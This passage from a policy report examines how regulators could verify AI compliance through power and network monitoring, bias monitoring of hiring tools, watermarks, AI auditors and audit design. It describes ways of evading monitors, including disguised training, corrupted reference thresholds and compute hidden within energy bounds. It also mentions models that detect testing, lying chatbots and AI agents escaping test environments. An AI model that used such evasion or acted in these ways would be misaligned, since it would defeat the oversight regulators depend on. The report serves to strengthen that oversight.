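A verification layer's lowest detection rate matters most, because a careful cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. A layer that would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden site only 20% of the time would catch such a cheat only 20% of the time. Several weak layers can still be effective together, since six independent layers that each had a 20% chance of finding a hidden site would have a combined chance of 74%.

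The three layers that depend on people need no new technology and could start soonest. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought operators could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers solved a long list of problems. Since then, researchers have made progress on network recorders and power sensors.

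### Recording the network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues published a design in June 2026 for a recorder on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Customers' requests and the model's answers all pass through these cables. The recorder would typically sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, and would treat each packet of data in the same way:

1. It removes places where the operator could hide a message. For example, it evens out the timing of packets and replaces some numbers in their headers with random ones that neither side chose alone.
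2. It hashes the packet's contents and sends the hash to the regulator. The operator keeps the contents.
3. Later, the regulator picks some hashes, and the operator must send the matching contents to a secure facility, which reruns the work without showing it to the regulator.

The operator can check that the recorder sends only hashes. A passive splitter in the optical cable gives each side a copy of the same light signal, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

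The operator would have to store a lot of data. One 100-gigabit link, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, carries about 1,080 terabytes a day at full capacity. Chatbot traffic is especially bulky because each token of an answer often travels in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes.

The recorder is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre unnoticed, since a secretly trained model is much less useful if the operator can't get it out. It cannot stop the hidden work itself, and it works only if inspectors also watch the building, so that nobody adds another cable or carries out a disk. It does not prevent people from hiding messages in the requests they send in, and it does nothing about data centres elsewhere. Recorders on the cables between chips could capture hidden training more directly, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover them in later work.

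The recorder exists only as a design so far. Its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

### Recognising training by its electricity use

Power sensors are further along and have been tested on real chips. To answer a question, a model processes text in one direction through its network. In training, the computer also works backwards through the network to calculate how to correct each weight, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. It then updates the weights. The speed of this update depends mainly on the chip's memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. These phases repeat throughout a training run and leave a pattern in the electricity supply.

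Two teams have used such patterns to build classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from the chip's built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the cables supplying power to a chip.

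| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | Nine counters in the chip, once a second | Outside probe, 10 million times a second |
| Chips | Nine types, from laptop to data centre | One Nvidia H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 1,610 recordings of five seconds each |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97%, on models not used to build the classifier |
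| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguise | 43% | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the teams tested different workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's result covers far more hardware, and their classifier still worked on types of chip it had not seen before. But the classifier needs trustworthy counters, and an operator who controls the software could send false readings. An outside probe avoids this problem, although somebody has to install it and stop the operator from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods of disguising training slowed it by between 28% and 69%.

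Both classifiers did worst against disguises missing from their training data, much like the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey of verification mechanisms included another approach, in which the regulator records what the declared work looks like on the operator's own chips, then flags anything that looks different. The regulator does not need examples of cheating to build such a monitor.

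Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with an external current probe on one H200. The recordings lasted 23.4 hours and used a language model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and idling. A program learned the normal range of 25 features of the current and scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

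On the test day, the chip alternated between declared work and 188 complete episodes of hidden training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In separate recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every kind of disguised training, including training that ran alongside inference.

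These are very good results for a monitor that had not been given any examples of training, but the disguises were not designed to defeat it. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, so an inspector would still have to find out what the chip had been running.

### Why a bad reference recording can go unnoticed

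The monitor depends on two sets of reference recordings. The program uses the first to learn what declared work looks like. Kimpson used the second to set the alarm threshold, choosing a value that 5% of the windows in that set scored above.

An incomplete reference can be easy to notice. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the regulator can at least tell that something is wrong.

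A corrupted threshold has the opposite effect. The second set contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes, so the threshold sat just below the 17 most unusual ones. Kimpson then added 18 windows, or 90 seconds, of training. Training scores higher than declared work, so these windows filled the top 5% and raised the threshold to the level of training. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It also flagged declared work less often than before, so a regulator would see fewer alerts and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

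An honest mistake can have the same effect. When idle time was missing from the first set but present in the second, the program treated idle time as very unusual, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and gave no false alarms.

A regulator can test for this by running some training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. That would expose the mistake with idle time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. But it would miss the 90 seconds of added training, because the corrupted monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, which scores higher than training mixed with inference. The test therefore has to resemble the kind of hidden work the regulator is worried about.

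Inspectors also need to make sure nobody trains a model while they record the reference. They should record on several days, since a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days. An operator that serves many models would need a reference covering all its kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test how much recording that would take.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

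One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 separately monitored chips would have about 11,400 false alarms an hour. This figure is uncertain because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came in that time. The chip ran declared inference for less than half an hour with no alarms, so the true rate for a busy chip could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the site. The classifier that used chip counters wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows, which would mean false flags on about 3,000 of the 100,000 chips at any moment.

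If inspectors could investigate one false alarm a day across 100,000 chips, each chip could trigger only one every 100,000 days, or about 274 years. That rate is about 270,000 times lower than one every 8.8 hours. Raising the threshold is unlikely to achieve this. It was 0.629, and the hidden run most similar to declared work had windows that scored as low as 0.658, so there was little room to raise it. Proving such a low rate would also be hard. To be 95% confident, the regulator would need about 7.2 million chip-hours without a false alarm, which would take all 100,000 chips three days, and it would have to be sure that nobody was secretly training a model during that time.

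Pooling the alarms is more promising, because a large training run uses many chips at once. At 11,400 false alarms an hour, about 190 chips would raise a false alarm in any given minute. If these alarms were independent, that number would usually vary by only about 14 either way and would almost never exceed 300 by chance. The regulator could therefore investigate only when more than 300 chips raised an alarm in the same minute. A hidden run on 1,000 chips would easily exceed that limit.

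But the alarms would probably not be independent. A software update or a new model could change the power use of every chip at the same moment and set off thousands of alarms. Operators would have to declare such changes in advance, and the regulator would need new reference recordings. Nobody has tested a monitor of this kind on even a few dozen chips at once.

Another option is to put one meter on the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a data centre in which one job took up 90% of the computing load. In a large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts as some chips slow down or overheat. A simple search for a steady rhythm found 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with moderate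 drift. A method from sonar that follows a changing rhythm found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes.

The false alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute window, which would mean nearly three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence from successive windows reduced this number. Each window gets a multiplier that depends on how its score ranks against windows without a large training run. A window that just makes the top 1% gets a multiplier of 5, while one near the middle gets 0.7. The alarm goes off when the running product of the multipliers exceeds 1,000, so five top-1% windows in a row are enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the alarm went off three times, or about once in two years for each building.

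The most effective disguise Kimpson and colleagues tried escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, the same disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train an equally good model. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second. However, the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and they did not test training runs that used less than a fifth of the load. Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the alarm.

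### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

A regulator enforcing a limit on training runs also needs to know how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the format and values of the numbers and on the chip's voltage, which makes it hard to check the declared work against the electricity bill.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy Nvidia A100 chips use per operation. For calculations with 16-bit numbers, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator that declares 1,000 such operations could honestly use up to 2,190 picojoules, so the regulator has to accept that total. If the declared work used only 1,100, the remaining 1,090 could power about 2,100 hidden operations of the kind that uses the least energy, at 0.51 picojoules each.

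The chip might not have time for all the hidden work. After allowing for that and for uncertainty about an idle chip's power use, the researchers calculated that the hidden work could equal at most 1.16 times what the chip could do at full capacity in the declared format. Real schedules may never reach this limit, but the researchers built some that used the same energy as honest work while hiding 41% of the chip's capacity. Electricity totals alone are therefore weak evidence.

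Rerunning the declared work would show how much energy it needs, and could cut the upper limit from 1.16 to 0.34. But this works only if the regulator knows the chip's clock speed, and no method is ready for checking that from outside. With further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 0.059.

The researchers studied single chips and do not know how the limit would change for a whole data centre. If the limit of 0.059 also applied to 100,000 chips, the operator could hide the work of 5,900. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, these chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about 20 days.

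### Looking for undeclared sites

These instruments only help with data centres that the regulator knows about. The largest sites are the easiest to find. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers anything larger easy to detect by satellite. Satellite images are available now, though Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to their six layers.

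Electricity records can help when a data centre looks like an ordinary building from above. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the site would look much like any other large industrial customer. The operator could also generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite and aerial images, because one method may reveal a site that the other misses.

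A developer could instead spread a training run over many small sites, using the methods for training over slow connections. Parshall examined how well the American electricity grid could reveal such sites. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips. That is the most that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would allow without registration. Each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and cooling adds 60%, so the site uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 households.

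Such a site would stand out if it had its own meter, because it runs day and night. A typical business's average load is about half its peak. Of 796 larger buildings with measured data, only six had a load steady enough to resemble a training site. Power companies have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, BC Hydro in Canada compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites at the peak, and the company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

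A site hidden behind the meter of a factory or large office is much harder to spot. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site. Inspectors would have to visit hosts at random. A run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need 131 sites, or about one host in 1,800. By the 3 ÷ *f* rule, inspectors would need about 5,400 visits over the two years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one site. The table gives Parshall's more exact figures, and its last column allows for small sites hidden in much larger hosts.

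| Size of hidden run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and more sites mean more people who might reveal them. Parshall expects each site to need a technician's visit about once a year, and electricians and building staff might also notice the equipment. Checking for runs of 10²⁶ operations looks affordable compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency carries out each year.

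These estimates assume that inspectors recognise the chips whenever they visit the right building, and that no site generates its own power. Much of the metering equipment is already in place, since about 85% of commercial meters in the United States record use at least hourly. A government would still have to decide when it may search customers' records, a question Parshall leaves aside. The method is much weaker between rival states, because a state hiding a site could falsify the grid data.

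Governments could also search using chip sales records, without relying on electricity. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors take random samples of AI chips and confirm who owns them and where they are, from the factory until they are destroyed. This needs record-keeping and inspectors more than new technology, but the records would have to be extremely accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, nearly 4,000 chips from that year would be missing, enough for what the paper calls a large-scale cluster. Governments would also have to trace chips sold before the records began.

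## Monitoring how AI systems behave in use

To find out whether a hiring tool gives women a fair chance, someone has to record the tool's decisions about real applicants and compare the results for women and men. Counting chips and computing operations cannot show this. Monitoring decisions in use can also catch problems that an audit before release would miss, because the applicants change, developers update their models, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

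### A monitoring pipeline for a hiring tool

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska et al., 2026) describes a monitoring system designed with InfoJobs, a recruitment platform with more than 10 million candidates. The main obstacle was personal data. Comparing ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to each, but EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act's exception for bias checks during development does not cover monitoring after release. Applicants could consent, but consent is valid only if they give it freely, and they may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

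The design therefore adds a third party that is independent of the employer, such as a research centre or a charity. It works in five steps:

1. The employer logs each application, the tool's score and ranking, and the final decision. The log should also identify the version of the model, so that an inspector can trace a decision later.
2. Once applicants know the result, the third party asks whether they will share details such as their ethnicity for monitoring. The employer never learns who agreed.
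3. The third party splits each answer into two numbers, keeps one, sends the other to the employer and deletes the original.
4. The two parties' computers jointly calculate the selection rate for each group. They use **secure multi-party computation**, which produces the result without showing either side the other's numbers.
5. If the gap between groups exceeds a threshold, the system alerts a person, who investigates.

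Suppose the code for "woman" is 2 and the third party picks the random number 58,213. The employer receives 58,215 and the third party keeps −58,213. These numbers add up to 2, but neither reveals the answer alone, provided the random number comes from a large enough range. If an applicant declines, the third party splits a dummy value the same way, so the employer cannot tell who declined.

The system doesn't need to sample, because simple arithmetic on every record takes little computing. InfoJobs processed 1,778,532 applications for 8,429 jobs in about 46 minutes, and one data scientist built the system in about five months, with some help. Sampling matters later, when people have to read individual applications. But the trial left out the hardest part of the design. It used only the age and gender that candidates had already given the platform, and InfoJobs itself acted as the third party.

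The method keeps data private but does not check that it is true. It assumes that both parties follow the procedure and do not pool their numbers. If an employer entered false decisions, the computers would calculate a false result. Cryptographic commitments and receipts for applicants could make entering false data harder.

### How much the selection rates can show

Suppose 2,000 men and 1,500 women apply in a year, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women share their sex. Among these, the tool selected 240 men (30%) and 150 women (25%). At 95% confidence, the margin of error on the gap is:

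1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 800 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 600) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points

The true gap is probably between 0.3 and 9.7 points, which is weak evidence that the tool favours men. The women's measured impact ratio is 0.83, but the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.70 to 0.99, so even with 1,400 people the regulator cannot tell whether the tool falls below the American four-fifths mark of 0.80.

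A regulator can learn much less from a single job. InfoJobs received an average of 211 applications per job. If half came from women and every applicant disclosed their sex, the margin of error at these selection rates would be about 12 percentage points.

Pooling many jobs narrows the margin of error but can hide a problem. For example, a company might have one large office with 9,000 applicants and no gap, and ten small offices with 100 applicants each and a gap of 10 points. The average gap is 1 point if offices are weighted by applicants, but about 9 points if every office counts equally. He et al. recommend reporting both averages.

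The margin of error also covers only chance, not the bias that can arise because applicants choose whether to share their details. Suppose the tool selected 300 of the 1,500 women, or 20%, and half of the selected women shared their details but only 37.5% of the rejected women did. The monitor would still show 25%, because 150 of the 600 women who shared their details were selected. If men's willingness to share did not depend on the result, the real gap would be 10 points, outside the range calculated above.

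Choosing the threshold for an alert is difficult too. If the monitor tested each of InfoJobs' 8,429 jobs at 95% confidence, it would flag about 420 by chance even if the tool treated everyone equally. A more sensible rule would be to send an alert only when the gap is large enough to matter, exceeds the margin of error and lasts into a second period. Investigators could then read a sample of applications and look for a cause, such as a penalty for career breaks. InfoJobs' team found it harder to set thresholds and help staff and clients interpret the results than to do the calculations, so the system was of limited immediate use for automatic alerts.

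### What the EU AI Act makes companies record

For high-risk systems such as hiring tools, the AI Act creates three sources of data. The first is automatic logs, which developers and the employers who use their tools must keep for at least six months. An applicant who complains after that might find that the logs have been deleted.

Developers must also run "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life, including data from customers. As He and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify how to design this monitoring. Two developers could therefore measure different gaps at different intervals, and a regulator might not be able to compare their results.

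Finally, developers must report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. But the developer first has to conclude that a breach took place, and it cannot determine that from a five-point gap in selection rates alone.

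The Act does not let regulators watch any of this in real time. They can demand logs, documents and datasets, but they have to know when to ask, and for hiring tools these duties start only in December 2027. Marks on AI-generated content travel with the content, so an official with the right detector can look for them without asking the company for its records.

### Marks on AI-generated content

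Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, as 高 reported. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice must use two methods, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. One is signed metadata, a note attached to the file. The other is an invisible **watermark**, a pattern in the content itself.

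This duty is easy to check. An official can request 300 images from a generator and run a detector on each. If the detector finds a mark in all of them, the official can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the generator's images lack one.

Compliance was low before the duty applied. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators during that period and found machine-readable marks from 19 of them (38%). Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks; one used both. Nine added a visible label, but users could remove five of these labels.

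In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies. They found none for seven, although new rules in California and the EU call for them. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every image from its own company's generator.

Marks also have to remain in place when content is shared. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded content with standard marks to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads as AI-generated and often removed the marks. Labels were rarer on posts about subjects that EU law treats as systemic risks, such as elections, where they arguably matter most. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified among these posts.

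Platforms differ greatly in how often they label test uploads. In March 2026, Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of its test uploads, while Instagram labelled 14% (15 of 105 images). In Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labelled 33% of posts (169 of 516).

Watermarks survive better than metadata, but they are not reliable enough by themselves. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested watermarks together with fingerprints, which are codes that software computes from an image and looks up in a register. Of the altered image copies, 69% were identified by at least one of the two methods. The methods can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals.

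Watermark detectors also raise false alarms. Those for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend looking for the specific code that a company is supposed to use. This suits a regulator who is checking a named company and knows what code to expect, but it is less useful to a journalist with an image of unknown origin.

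Text is harder to mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When two words would do equally well, such as "begin" and "start", a model normally chooses between them at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one it uses. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count how often the word choices match it.

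Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of the SynthID-Text watermark on two open models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector found 39% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long and 56% to 59% of those with 400 tokens. It did little better than chance on code, which leaves a model few free choices of token. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of prose. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

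These rates are too low to justify accusing a student of using AI, but high enough to check whether a company marks its text. If an official collected 300 passages of 200 tokens from a chatbot, the detector would flag about 117 if the company marked its text this way and about 3 if it did not. The official would need the company's key or a detector that uses it. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a detection service that it would run itself. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company would then set the error rate and settle disputes about its own product. They want accredited auditors and published error rates.

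The mark is also a proxy for the public aim of keeping people from being deceived about what they see or read. It does not help them if platforms remove it or never show it. Content without a mark may still be AI-generated, and a person may have written a marked text and then asked a model to edit it heavily.

### Auditors that are AI systems themselves

Many violations leave no mark that a detector could find. Deciding whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice, for example, takes judgement, and AI systems can read far more conversations than people can. Marino and Lane suggest that their automated Inspector could itself be a language model. They worry more about the Inspector passing an unlawful system than failing a lawful one. They propose a set of test cases to measure both kinds of error but give no detection rates.

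Other work has had mixed results. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to spot a chatbot's lies, and these did well on familiar types of lie but much worse on new ones. The AI agents that read transcripts for METR made mistakes that people were slow to notice.

Even an accurate AI auditor would raise many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations break a rule, and the auditor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 10,890 alarms, more than nine in ten of them false. At five minutes per conversation, people could still review every alarm in about 900 hours, compared with about 83,000 hours to read all the conversations.

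The conversations that the auditor passes are a bigger concern. If people reread a random sample of 300 and find no violations, they can be 95% confident only that less than 1% of the passed conversations are violations. The auditor could still have missed up to about 9,900 violations, eleven times as many as it found.

Adding a second AI auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent auditors that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1%. If both learned from similar data, they might miss the same 10%. An auditor built from the model it is checking may be especially likely to make the same mistakes as that model, and a cleverly worded conversation might mislead both. Regulators should use auditors from different developers, test them with planted violations and have people recheck some of the cases that pass.

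They can also test an AI auditor for simple biases. When Nemecek and colleagues used a language model to compare the quality of marked and unmarked text, they gave it each pair in both orders, because it might favour whichever text came first.

### When to audit and how much evidence to require

Someone also has to decide how often to check the figures that companies report. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure, such as the share of complaints it upheld, every six months for six years. An auditor checks some of the twelve reports. The simulation tests several audit policies against companies that misreport in different ways, usually by about five percentage points.

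Keeping the dates secret made the largest difference. A dishonest company that knew them in advance could avoid detection completely. Similarly, pollution in the United States fell on days when air monitors were running. In all 30 simulations, an auditor who drew four dates at random and kept them private caught both kinds of misreporting tested, taking an average of 1.3 reporting periods for one kind and 2.1 for the other.

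More frequent audits do not help if each report is based on too few cases. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error is about 3 points, so an auditor can detect a 5-point misstatement. With 100 cases, the margin is almost 10 points, and none of the fixed schedules detected the misstatement. When the auditor required at least 500 cases, it flagged the problem at its first audit. But this rule would also flag an honest company with few cases.

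Under another policy, auditors began with two scheduled audits and switched to auditing every period after finding a gap of more than 4 points. Compared with four regular audits, this policy halved the amount of misreporting in unaudited periods, but auditors took four periods instead of two to detect a constant misstatement.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, four audits have a 19% chance of doing so at least once. A stricter threshold kept this chance at 6.5% or less, but in one case it raised the average time to detection from 2.7 reporting periods to 4.2, a delay of about nine months.

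In the simulation, every audit reveals the true figure, which makes the auditor's work too easy. The simulation also leaves out fines and profits, so it cannot predict how often real companies would misreport. But the case for secret dates and a minimum number of cases rests on simple statistics, and a regulator could adopt both cheaply.

### Aims that resist measurement

Monitoring, however frequent, cannot determine what a fair result would be. A hiring tool can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another, and European courts do not decide discrimination cases by a fixed number. He and colleagues explain that a court may find discrimination even if a tool does well on a chosen measure, and may accept a large gap between groups if the employer had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but someone still has to weigh the circumstances.

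Some measures also depend on facts that nobody has recorded. To check whether qualified men and women had the same chance, the monitor must know who was qualified. A large platform cannot have people assess every candidate, so it may rely on an algorithm's matching score. If that score undervalues women's experience, the monitor will count some qualified women as unqualified and miss the harm.

Small groups cause a similar difficulty. A tool might treat women and older applicants fairly overall but unfairly reject older women from one ethnic minority. If only 30 such women apply and the tool selects about a quarter of them, the margin of error on their selection rate is more than 15 percentage points. More data would eventually narrow that margin, but the developer may have replaced the tool by then.

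The risk of rare catastrophes is even harder to measure, because a regulator cannot wait for enough of them to calculate a rate. Ten years without a disaster would rule out only an annual risk above about 26%, at 95% confidence. An annual risk of 1% would be alarming, but ten years would usually pass without a disaster. Regulators can count warning signs instead, such as AI agents escaping from test environments, but nobody knows how many escapes to expect for each disaster. A fall in the count might also mean that companies had become worse at noticing escapes.

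### The privacy objection

Constant monitoring can do harm. Logs of job applications and chatbot conversations contain intimate information, and a government that collects them to check companies' compliance could later use them to watch citizens. People may also stop asking a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem if they think an official might read the conversation.

One technical response is to leave the records where they are and release only totals, as in the InfoJobs design, but totals can still reveal information about individuals. If only one woman applies for a job, the women's selection rate shows whether she was selected. If a dashboard updates every day, someone could subtract yesterday's total from today's to work out a single new applicant's result. A monitor should therefore withhold figures for small groups and avoid very frequent updates, though both measures make problems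 slower to detect.

Another reply is **differential privacy**, which adds random noise to each total so that no one person's data changes the result much. Suppose the noise typically changes a count by 20. If the tool selected 150 of 600 women, their selection rate would shift by about 3 points, which an official could allow for. If it selected 15 of 60, the rate would shift by 33 points and be useless. He and colleagues preferred secure computation because it gives exact totals.

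Text watermarks raise a different privacy concern. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by finding which key matches its watermark. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, but outsiders cannot tell from the text whether a company uses separate keys. Someone would have to inspect how the company manages its keys.

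These methods protect people while the monitor calculates totals, but an investigation usually needs individual records. In the InfoJobs design, the third party deletes each applicant's original answer, so an investigator who found a gap could not look up which rejected applicants belonged to the affected group. Investigators would have to ask applicants to come forward, or the system would have to keep their answers recoverable, which would weaken its protection. He and colleagues also leave open who would qualify as the trusted third party and who would choose it.

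## Who should run verification, and what the law can do without it

The InfoJobs design needs a third party that applicants can trust, and every other kind of check needs a trusted third party too. Someone has to hold the commitments, install the power meters, choose the test cases and decide what to do after an alarm. Four kinds of institution could do this work.

| | Who builds the tools | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
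|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Public scientists and contractors | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The government, which may keep them secret | The government |
| Licensed private regulators | Competing private firms | The companies they regulate | The private regulator and the government that audits it | The private regulator; the government can cancel its licence |
| Independent auditors | Auditing firms | Usually the audited company | The company in full, sometimes a regulator, the public in summary | The company, unless a law gives a regulator power |
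| International body | Its own staff or the member states together | Member states | Member governments | Member governments |

### A government laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models with its own scientists, but only by agreement with the companies. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make such testing compulsory and put the Department of Energy in charge. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department's staff would attack each model at least as hard as they expect real attackers to, arrange blind tests where feasible and give the developer a formal risk report. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model when the bill forbade it, would pay at least $1 million a day.

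A public laboratory has no clients to please, it can use classified information about weapons, and the government can turn its findings into orders. But it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and it answers to politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received a request to report informally to a White House office. If they complied, a company that wanted a lenient verdict might need to persuade only that office.

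Governments can also keep their methods secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing AI models by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it. It was also unclear whether American companies could still share models with foreign governments, and Britain's institute depends on that sharing.

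### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the required results and leave the checking to private firms. For the hiring tool, a government might decide that the gap between men's and women's selection rates must not exceed five percentage points without a good reason. To get a licence, a private firm would have to show that it can keep the tools it supervises within that limit. Every employer with such a tool would have to buy supervision from a licensed firm. That firm would write its own technical requirements, penalise violations, and check the tool, perhaps with software that samples its decisions. The government would audit the firm's results and could cancel its licence.

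Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to build the necessary technology themselves, and they expect competition to produce better and cheaper checks. Elected officials would still choose the aim. One firm could hold licences in several countries, and governments could recognise each other's licences. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model will not suit every case.

Licensing regulators works only if the government can measure their results. For hiring, it can compare hiring gaps at companies under different regulators. For catastrophes, it would learn very little from comparing regulators' records. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 82% chance, so the government would probably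 renew both licences.

### Auditors with graded levels of assurance

Independent auditors would have less power than private regulators, because they would report on a company without governing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The costs are the paper's very rough estimates.

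| Level and length | Access | What an auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; the company's own statements | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate: months | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; internal safety documents; interviews across departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
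| AAL-3, high: several years | All weights and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampered monitoring equipment; chips compromised during manufacture | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; chip attestation; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

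Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The top two levels were not feasible in January 2026, and AAL-4 depends on most of the verification technology that researchers are still developing. Brundage and colleagues guessed that late 2027 was the earliest feasible date, if large investments began soon.

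Finding skilled auditors and persuading reluctant companies to grant access is likely to be harder than paying for audits. If a developer spends $10 billion on AI over three years, audits at $5 million a year would cost 0.15% of that sum.

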